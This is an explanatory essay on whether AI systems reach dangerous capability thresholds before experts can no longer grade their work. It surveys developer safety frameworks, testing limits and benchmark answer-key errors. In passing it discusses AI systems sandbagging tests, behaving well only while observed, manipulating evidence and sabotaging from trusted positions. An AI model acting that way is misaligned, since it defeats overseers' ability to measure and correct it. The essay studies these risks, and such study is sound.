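# Whether AI reaches dangerous capability thresholds before it exceeds expert judgment

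## What does the question ask, and why does the order matter?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into critical computer networks. Many have promised to act on the results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such safety plans in 2025. The plans typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to add stronger safeguards if a system reaches a stated level of capability. Such a level is a danger threshold, the point at which a developer or government says that serious harm becomes possible and stronger safeguards are due. These commitments depend on people being able to tell what a system can do, and people disagree about how long that will remain possible.

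The argument starts from a contrast between capabilities and motivations. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, an early paper on the subject, separates tests of whether a system has dangerous capabilities from tests of its propensity to use them for harm. Capabilities look easier to check. A system that writes a working piece of attack software has proved that it can. Good conduct in a test proves much less, because a system with harmful aims might recognize the test and behave well until it is over. Some evaluators set traps in which a system could apparently do harm unobserved. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out, a trap can catch bad behavior but cannot establish good motives. The verification asymmetry is the claim that what an AI system can do is easier to check than what it is trying to do. (Taylor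 (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, uses the same phrase for something else, the gap between the growth of AI capabilities and people's capacity to check them.)

Skeptics reply that this advantage shrinks as systems overtake their examiners. A chemist who can mark a student's plan for a synthesis may struggle to mark one better than any chemist could devise. Testing already shows signs of strain. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that most of the developer Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy to measure the limits of one 2026 model, and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

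The answer to the skeptics is that the shrinking may come too late to matter. A system less capable than some virologists could still help an amateur do something terrible that virologists already understand. The ordering claim is that systems cross the danger thresholds before they reach the limit of expert judgment. In a given domain, that limit is the point past which qualified people, with time and ordinary tools, can no longer reliably grade a system's work. If the claim is right, people can see the danger and respond while experts can still judge what the systems produce.

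### Better than the experts, or beyond their judgment?

A system can exceed expert performance long before it exceeds expert judgment, and chess is the clearest case. Players and programs receive Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. The highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in May 2014, according to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research center. On an engine rating list reported by the chess site Chessdom, the program Leela Chess Zero was rated 3,670 and its rival Stockfish 37 points higher. The difference between human and engine ratings means little because people and engines mostly play in separate pools, but nobody doubts that the engines are stronger. Eng
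ine ratings can still be compared with each other. Under the standard Elo formula, Stockfish's lead means it should score about 55% of the available points in a match against Leela. Someone who would lose every game to both programs can find out which is better by having them play each other and counting the results.

The counting works because chess has ground truth, a fact that settles whether an answer is right without anyone's opinion. Checkmate is such a fact, but there is usually nothing comparable for a single move in the middle of a game. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observe that people can easily tell whether a chess program won, but not whether each of its decisions was correct. Whether human judgment in chess has failed therefore depends on what people try to grade.

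Even at the level of moves, people can still judge a chess program to some extent. Fluri and colleagues looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value under the rules. For instance, when a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should not change once the player makes it. They ran this check on Leela with 400,000 positions. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of cases. In a related check, on a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move it had recommended. An amateur can see that at least one of those estimates is badly wrong. These checks can reveal errors, but a program that passes all of them could still be mistaken.

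Written tests with answer keys can also measure models that outperform human experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites results on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists average about 70% and leading models scored 85 to 88%.

Testing becomes difficult when nobody can produce the answer key. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the post-comprehension regime, which it defines as beginning when existing ways of testing can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. At that point, there is at least one of four things people cannot do: reliably write hard enough questions, verify a proposed reference answer, assess an answer as a whole, or distinguish a difficult question from a badly posed one. Here too the loss can be partial. Experts may be unable to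 certify a 50-page proof but still able to check one alleged error on page 31 in an afternoon. Different kinds of grading can therefore fail at different times, which makes the limit of expert judgment harder to date.

Dangerous capabilities are much harder to test directly than skill at chess, because nobody can responsibly let an amateur try to build a biological weapon to see if it works. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual alternative, measuring proxy tasks, such as whether a model can help the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen. The proxy may have perfect ground truth, but experts still have to judge whether success on it means that the real harm has become feasible.

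### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

A test result also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a system to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team built better supporting software around the same model, and its score rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing setup.

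To interpret a score, evaluators usually want a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Without these details, "human level" could mean the performance of anyone from a distracted volunteer to a leading specialist. An uplift study instead gives some participants an AI system and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compares how well they do. For assessing misuse, the difference, called uplift, is often more relevant than the system's own score.

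All these methods are better at showing that a system has a capability than that it lacks one. One genuine success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions. A failure might mean that the system cannot do it, or that the evaluators used poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. The system might also have been sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in the test. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace by now that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged the tests available at the time insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

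How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, evaluators need only find what a malicious person could get out of the system, so a team with more skill and better access than the attackers can in principle find it. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator elicited. Training a system directly on the dangerous task can counter sandbagging, but they doubt this helps with skills beyond the human range, because people have no examples of those skills to train it on. The verification asymmetry is therefore strongest for skills that people can demonstrate themselves.

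*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every test result as a minimum and leaving a conservative margin above it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions do not show that the models had crossed the threshold.

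### Putting dates on the ordering claim

For any one domain, three quantities make the claim more precise:

- D is the date on which a system crosses the danger threshold.
- J is the date on which experts can no longer grade systems' work in that domain reliably.
- L is the time that people need to measure the capability and respond to it.

The bare ordering claim is that D comes before J. To be useful in practice, the claim must be that **D + L comes before J**, because experts need time to notice the problem, establish how serious it is and put working safeguards in place before AI exceeds their judgment.

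Suppose a system crosses some threshold in January 2031. Its developer tests every four months, so the change might go unnoticed until May. A careful trial takes another six months and new safeguards take three. L is then 13 months, and the response is complete in February 2032. If expert judgment fails in June 2032, there are four months to spare. Now let the trial take a year. The response is complete only in August, two months too late, although the threshold still came 17 months before the limit of judgment. (All these dates are invented.)

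A developer can add safeguards without understanding everything a system does, so one willing to act on suspicion can shorten L a great deal. But measuring is not the only part of L that needs competent graders, because someone still has to check that the safeguards contain the capability in question. A newer model may have arrived in the meantime.

This last problem has already come up. When Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of if-then commitments (updated to version 3.4 in July 2026), it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful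 models were available by the time such studies ended. Faster AI progress does little to shorten laboratory work. If progress doubles in speed, the calendar time between D and J roughly halves, while L may hardly change.

Developers can try to start the response before D by watching for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between precursor and danger may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the dangerous capability may arrive without the expected precursor. The approach also depends on people guessing correctly what to look for.

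### What depends on the answer

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. If the ordering claim is true in its useful form, the dilemma becomes easier. Governments and developers could tie strong measures to the results of capability evaluations and expect those results in time. They would not first have to solve the harder problem of determining a system's motives, although they might need to for systems that come after J.

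If the claim is false, a threshold in a safety plan may never trigger, or may trigger when nobody can interpret the result. A reassuring test result would then be weak grounds for releasing a system. Developers would have to set their thresholds much lower, adopt safeguards before they had proof of danger, or find ways of checking that rely less on expert graders. Each option has drawbacks, and some of the burden would fall on harmless systems.

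The claim could also hold in some domains and fail in others, because D, J and L can each differ between biology, cyber offense and automated AI research. That would be only partly reassuring, because a general-purpose system is released with all its abilities. A developer that can judge the system's ability in biology but not in AI research still has to make a single decision about whether to release it. The domains also may not be independent. Barnett and Thiergart warn that if AI systems take over AI research, capabilities could advance faster than human evaluators can follow, which would bring J forward in the other domains.

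## How high are the danger thresholds set compared with human experts?

When a system crosses a danger threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and so far developers have mostly set their own. Anthropic notes that laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's separate document for such rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, depends on legal thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. Those thresholds involve no comparison with what people can do, whereas the companies' own thresholds usually do, though sometimes only by implication.

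Three documents contain most of the danger thresholds: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April; and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI admitted in August that its rulebook was outdated and began rewriting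 all of it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

The thresholds fall roughly into three tiers, according to whose abilities the system has to supply, match or exceed:

- In the novice tier, a system helps people with little training do what trained people can already do.
- In the expert tier, it helps skilled people do more than they otherwise could.
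- In the field tier, it does the experts' work in their place, outperforms them or speeds up a whole field.

| Domain | Threshold | What a system must do to cross it | Human comparator | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people make and use known kinds of weapon | Someone with a science or engineering degree | Novice |
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Help novices create known threats | Someone with basic technical training | Novice |
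| Biology | Google, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm | Resources given, skill not | Probably novice |
| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for scarce expertise in developing new weapons | One of a few hundred leading specialists | Expert |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | An expert; none for the second route | Expert or field |
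| Cyber offense | OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Skilled attackers, by implication | Expert |
| Cyber offense | Google, uplift level 1 | Add severe expected harm through high-impact attacks | None | Unclear |
| Cyber offense | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or run new kinds of attack, without human help | The best attackers, by implication | Field |
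| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help as much as an engineer assigned to every researcher would | A mid-career research engineer | Expert |
| AI research | Google, acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially | The historical pace | Field |
| AI research | Google, automation level 1 | Do the work of any of Google's teams improving AI, at similar cost | A research team | Field |
| AI research | Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of progress | A company's research staff, or the earlier pace | Field |
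| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Improve itself through fully automated research | The best scientists, or the pace of 2024 | Field |

### Novices with help

The lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, which also covers chemical weapons, applies to systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Such a system is dangerous because of the number of people it could help. Far more people have a science degree than could produce a pathogen, so the system can add a great deal of risk even if it provides only existing knowledge.

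Thresholds in this tier are below expert level by definition. Trained people already understand these kinds of weapons, and a specialist can judge whether a system's advice is correct. If every danger threshold were like this, it would be much easier to support the claim that AI reaches dangerous thresholds before it exceeds expert judgment.

The wording sets only a minimum, though, so a system could be well ahead of specialists in some respects by the time it crosses the threshold. It might answer any written question about a procedure long before it can talk a beginner through it at a laboratory bench. Even if a specialist confirms that the instructions are correct, showing that a beginner could follow them requires an uplift study, which takes time.

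Google's biological threshold is harder to compare with human expertise because it concerns "low to medium resourced actors", which would include a trained microbiologist with little money. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. If each new model were compared only with models already on sale, the public could gain dangerous capabilities through a series of small increases without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes harder to test against as fewer people work without AI.

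### Experts with help

Anthropic's higher biological threshold is unusually specific about the people involved. It covers a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Without the model, or with only the best AI of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there are "hundreds" of them.

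The model therefore has to "functionally substitute" for a top specialist, which puts the threshold near the top of the human range but not above it. Judging a design is usually easier than producing one, so specialists should still be able to assess the model's work when it crosses the threshold. But few people could do this, and a developer would have to find them and persuade them to help. They would also have to predict how an agent that has never been made would behave, because making it to find out would be irresponsible. The margin before expert judgment fails is probably much smaller here than in the novice tier.

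*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, which is an effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Technology companies regularly hire and review such engineers, so many people could judge the work. But judging the work isn't enough to establish whether a system has the same effect as hundreds of extra engineers, because that depends on how well the researchers use it.

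The thresholds for cyber offense have the least settled wording. Google asks for "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" without indicating who receives it, so the threshold would cover help that turns beginners into competent criminals as well as help that makes a government's best hackers slightly better. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the omission odd but grants that there is an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Yet in its own proposal for legislation, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that the law should cover. OpenAI's two levels offer the clearest comparison with human experts. Skilled people already do what counts as High, whereas Critical describes breadth and independence that few if any human teams have.

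### Replacing a research staff

Google and Anthropic each have two versions of their AI research threshold, one based on automation and the other on speed. The two versions relate to expert judgment in different ways.

Google and Anthropic set their thresholds for automating AI research at roughly the level of human experts. Google's applies to a system that can do the work of any of its teams focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at costs within a factor of five. A system could meet either threshold even if good researchers could grade everything it produced. The difficulty would be the volume of work, since the system could do the graders' own jobs many times over. OpenAI's Critical level goes further, because one way to reach it is to be a superhuman research scientist. Such a system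 outperforms experts by definition, but they may or may not still be able to judge its work.

Measuring speed requires less grading of individual pieces of work. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress within one year. In its example, developers ordinarily triple the computation they use each year and also triple what they get out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. A doubled pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

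A company can look for this in its own records. Google says it may do so for its AI research levels because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into AI research. Its own experience is therefore less likely to understate what a model can do than it would be in biology, where attackers might work harder than Google to draw dangerous help out of a model. However, Google's acceleration level applies only once a system "has been used" to speed up progress, so the faster progress will already be under way. Anthropic will also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on that basis.

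Anthropic expects human judgment to be under pressure by this point. It warns in its policy that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at manipulating evidence, so it recommends that developers examine whether much of their key evidence is suspect. Google warns that someone with enough computing power and a fully automated research system could reach far stronger capabilities in a short time. Even if AI reaches the threshold first, it could exceed expert judgment very soon afterward. The definitions in this tier give the least support to the claim that the threshold comes first.

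### How the thresholds have moved

None of these levels has stayed the same for long, and revising them can change whether AI reaches them before it exceeds expert judgment. If a developer raises a threshold, AI systems cross it later, but the date when they exceed expert judgment doesn't change, so the gap between the two dates shrinks.

Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research have generally moved upward. Its first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for systems that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level required its stricter safeguards. That month it also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was for systems that could fully automate entry-level research work,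 and the higher one was for systems that could dramatically speed up AI development.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold at the level of a junior researcher, though Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be sensible. A separate threshold covers AI systems that might carry out sabotage from a position of trust, and it isn't defined by comparison with humans.

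Anthropic revised its AI research threshold again in July 2026 to settle whether it is crossed when AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains also multiply to nine. But Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly. If that pace was ninefold a year, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year to cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives grounds to expect more of the same, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. This reasoning is defensible, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress, measured this way, without crossing the threshold.

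In April 2026, Google added lower warning levels, called "tracked" levels, which use a lighter version of its usual process. One covers weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It requires less harm than before but concerns the same kind of actor. Anthropic has changed the kind of actor in its higher biological threshold. In March 2025 the threshold concerned state programs of moderate means, and it now concerns the well-funded team with recent PhDs.

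### Are the thresholds only conventions?

Given all these changes, one could object that the thresholds are conventions, which companies set partly by what they can measure and afford. If so, we can learn little about where danger begins from the order in which systems cross them. There may also be a selection effect, because if companies write thresholds only for dangers that people can measure, systems will seem to reach those thresholds while measurement is still possible.

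According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the risk be measurable. OpenAI put autonomous replication, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards into separate research categories, for risks that are less well understood or lack adequate tests. Some of these abilities could make a system hard to judge. Anthropic wants to cover automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but currently tests only for AI research. It says this is partly because current systems are probably strong in that field and partly because the field is easy to assess.

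Money may also affect whether a company declares a threshold crossed. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, observes that such costly consequences gave the company an incentive not to make that declaration. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes Google's reliance on its own judgment with little external accountability.

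The developers say they start from the harm instead. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It has also set an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, though it calls research on the subject nascent. Anthropic says it revised its higher biological threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. It has also kept its AI research threshold despite admitting that it has "proven difficult to operationalize", which suggests that it doesn't choose thresholds only for being easy to measure.

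Some critics complain that the thresholds have too little to do with measurement. *The current state of RSPs* argues that companies name dangerous capabilities only in general terms because good tests are hard to design in advance. It proposes a "LeCun test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic of AI catastrophe. A policy passes if it would still produce safe behavior, or at least fail conspicuously, at a rival company that adopted it and put someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. According to the essay, nobody knows how to write a policy that passes without being extremely conservative. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying fixed tests in its policy, explaining that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early.

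A revision also doesn't prove that the earlier threshold was right. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic asks people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption for or against changing a policy. That seems fair, but it requires reasons that outsiders can examine. The July 2026 revision came with such a reason. Anthropic gave a general explanation for dropping the entry-level research threshold, which was that it had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. That is a measurement problem, so by citing it Anthropic partly concedes the objection.

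The objection is stronger for AI research than for the threshold where novices gain the abilities of trained people. The case for the novice threshold would hold even if no company had written it down, because many more people could do harm once it was crossed. Its exact position is still arbitrary, since no natural boundary separates "significant" help from ordinary help. In AI research, companies have less evidence to go on. Nobody has seen a runaway acceleration, so the threshold of a doubled pace is a round number and not one drawn from an observed case. If danger begins at a lower level of automation, systems could become dangerous before they reach the official threshold. That would support the bare claim that danger comes first, but people would not be acting on the danger.

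### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards before they know that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the model needed the stricter safeguards. Under this precautionary activation, safeguards start when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Because ruling a capability out is harder than ruling it in, the safeguards will tend to take effect early.

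Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. Anthropic dropped it the following year because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. But if Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies some safeguards before models reach the critical levels, as part of normal development.

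In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing as though new models could reach its High level, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. The following August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

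Precaution can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, a system crossed a threshold in January 2031 and the response was complete 13 months later. If the developer had started the three months of work on safeguards in October 2030, when its tests could no longer exclude the capability, the safeguards would have been ready by the time the system crossed the threshold.

The weakness is that a developer may say "we cannot rule it out" either because the system has become more capable or because the tests have become too easy to show whether it has. Once every new model passes the quick tests, every new model triggers the precaution, and the trigger no longer indicates how dangerous any of them is. A developer can accept this if it is willing to keep the safeguards on permanently, but it has more trouble convincing anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade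 other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case".

Being wrong also has greater consequences at higher tiers, because the safeguards are more demanding. Anthropic says it could adopt its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost without other companies doing the same. Fully automated AI research would require much more. Google recommends the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organization RAND, and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it, even though this might substantially hinder innovation. RAND considers the fifth level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, impossible at present. A company may filter biology questions when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, but it is much less likely to rebuild its security or delay its research because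 of similar doubts. It would need those larger measures in the tier where expert judgment is most likely to fail.

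## When does a system pass what experts can judge?

Experts can grade an answer by checking it against one they already know is right, following its reasoning, comparing it with another answer, or acting on it and observing the outcome. These methods require different things of the grader, so a system's answers can become too hard to grade by one method while the others still work.

Knowing the answer is usually the first method to fail, because the grader must have already solved the problem. Following the reasoning requires less, since many people can check a derivation they would never have thought of. It fails when there are too many steps, the steps are too unfamiliar, or the system doesn't show them. Comparing answers can be easier still. If two long derivations reach different results, a grader can look for the line where they diverge and judge only that line. Observing the outcome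 doesn't require understanding the answer. For example, an engineer can measure how much charge a new battery holds without knowing why the design works.

This order has exceptions. Two answers from the same model may contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it, even though an expert who read either one carefully might have found it. Some outcomes arrive decades too late to be useful, and in biology the most important outcome is one that nobody should cause. The limit of expert judgment in a domain therefore depends on which methods are available there.

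Most of these methods rely on an answer being easier to check than to produce, which is often the case. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The advantage largely disappears when the claim is that something is absent. If a system reports that a million-line program has no exploitable flaw, confirming this could take a search as thorough as the system's own. An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of research problems in theoretical physics, warns that matching numbers and working code do not by themselves establish that an argument is valid.

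### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physicists have already seen their answer keys fail. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, asking for the hardest they could come up with whose answers were simple to verify and difficult to guess. Contributors often adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem moves a calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, from five dimensions to four. This took one of the physicists who wrote the original paper about a day, and the team estimates that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

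A program compared the systems' numerical answers with the key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, answered 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Each system had only one run, so small differences between them may be luck.

Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the team consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The specialists had made mistakes on problems they had chosen and solved themselves, but they could still find those mistakes once they knew that Astra's answer differed from theirs.

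If Astra and a contributor had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and Astra would have received credit. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more plausible. The one remaining failure is also debatable. The problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, no other system solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution plays on the terms of the question.

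Wrong answer keys are much more common in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, explains that they tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The remaining questions, about 13,000, went to human reviewers.

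Discarding the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose, for illustration, that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the others. The filter leaves 190 good questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the key. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models could answer 98% of the good questions, only 19 of those would remain, and the error rate would be about 72%. The better the models, the more the test depends on human reviewers to catch errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, that exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

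Estimates of the error rate vary with the method. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of the test's answers in chemistry and biology. The test's makers then had experts review a similar set of questions and found a disagreement rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire test with experts and AI models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the team corrected the problem or the answer. The 689 uncertain questions may be more worrying for the future of grading. Some needed specialists the team didn't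 have, but others involved disagreements among experts that nobody could resolve.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited the answers that the usual grading had marked wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the automatic grader and only eight to the model. At least 43% of the physics questions were therefore defective. On the remaining 116, the model scored 79%, compared with 47% on the original set.

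One of the faulty keys shows how little expertise it can take to find an error. The question concerns the apparent angles between stars, and asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gave −√2. Since a cosine is never greater than 1, neither quantity can be negative, and nor can their ratio. Anyone who remembers some school trigonometry can see that the key is wrong without being able to solve the problem. (The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.)

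Across four physics tests, the auditors attributed only 12 of 250 rejected answers to mistakes by the model. They did not check the answers that the original grading had accepted, some of which may have been wrong. The auditors were physics PhD students, and they also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which could have influenced them.

People can still find real mistakes in the models' answers. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. It then added their reciprocals, but the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. The audits are therefore evidence that experts have trouble writing a reliable answer key in advance, and much weaker evidence that they cannot judge an answer when they examine it closely. They also provide little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, because Humanity's Last Exam excludes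 questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

### More reasoning than people can read

Even people who can follow an argument need time to do so, and AI has made arguments easy to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 conference, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions. The program committee has 99 members, so even if every paper had only one reader, each member would have to read about 17 papers, up from about eight at the earlier number of submissions.

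The committee's reason is that AI tools help people write papers that solve important problems they don't understand. Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows reviewers to use language models if the authors consent.

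A talk shows whether the author understands the proof, not whether the proof is right, so a correct proof that no person understood could fail this test. The test is still a sensible way to ration attention, and a conference has good reasons to want speakers who can answer questions.

The submission count shows a shortage of graders, but it doesn't show that they can't judge the papers they read. AI may not be the only cause of the growth, although submissions to two other conferences in the field rose by 50% and 66%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have an advantage over a conference, because they can choose how many answers to grade. If a system produces 10,000 research results, they can examine 50 at random. This works for estimating how good the system usually is, but works badly if the danger lies in one exceptional result.

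### Proofs that people did not find

In mathematics, people can establish that a result is correct even when no person could have found it. They can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. This check is just as reliable when the proof's author is more capable. Chandra and colleagues list several famous problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and a conjecture about percolation. Both have formal proofs. In some AI-assisted mathematics, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

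People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. The percolation conjecture, for example, concerns an infinite grid in which each link is open with the same probability. The open links form an infinite cluster above a critical probability but not below it. The conjecture was that they form none at exactly the critical probability. Mathematicians had long known this for two dimensions and for sufficiently high dimensions, but not for three. If someone had accidentally defined the grid as always two-dimensional, the proof-checking program would have accepted a valid proof of an old result.

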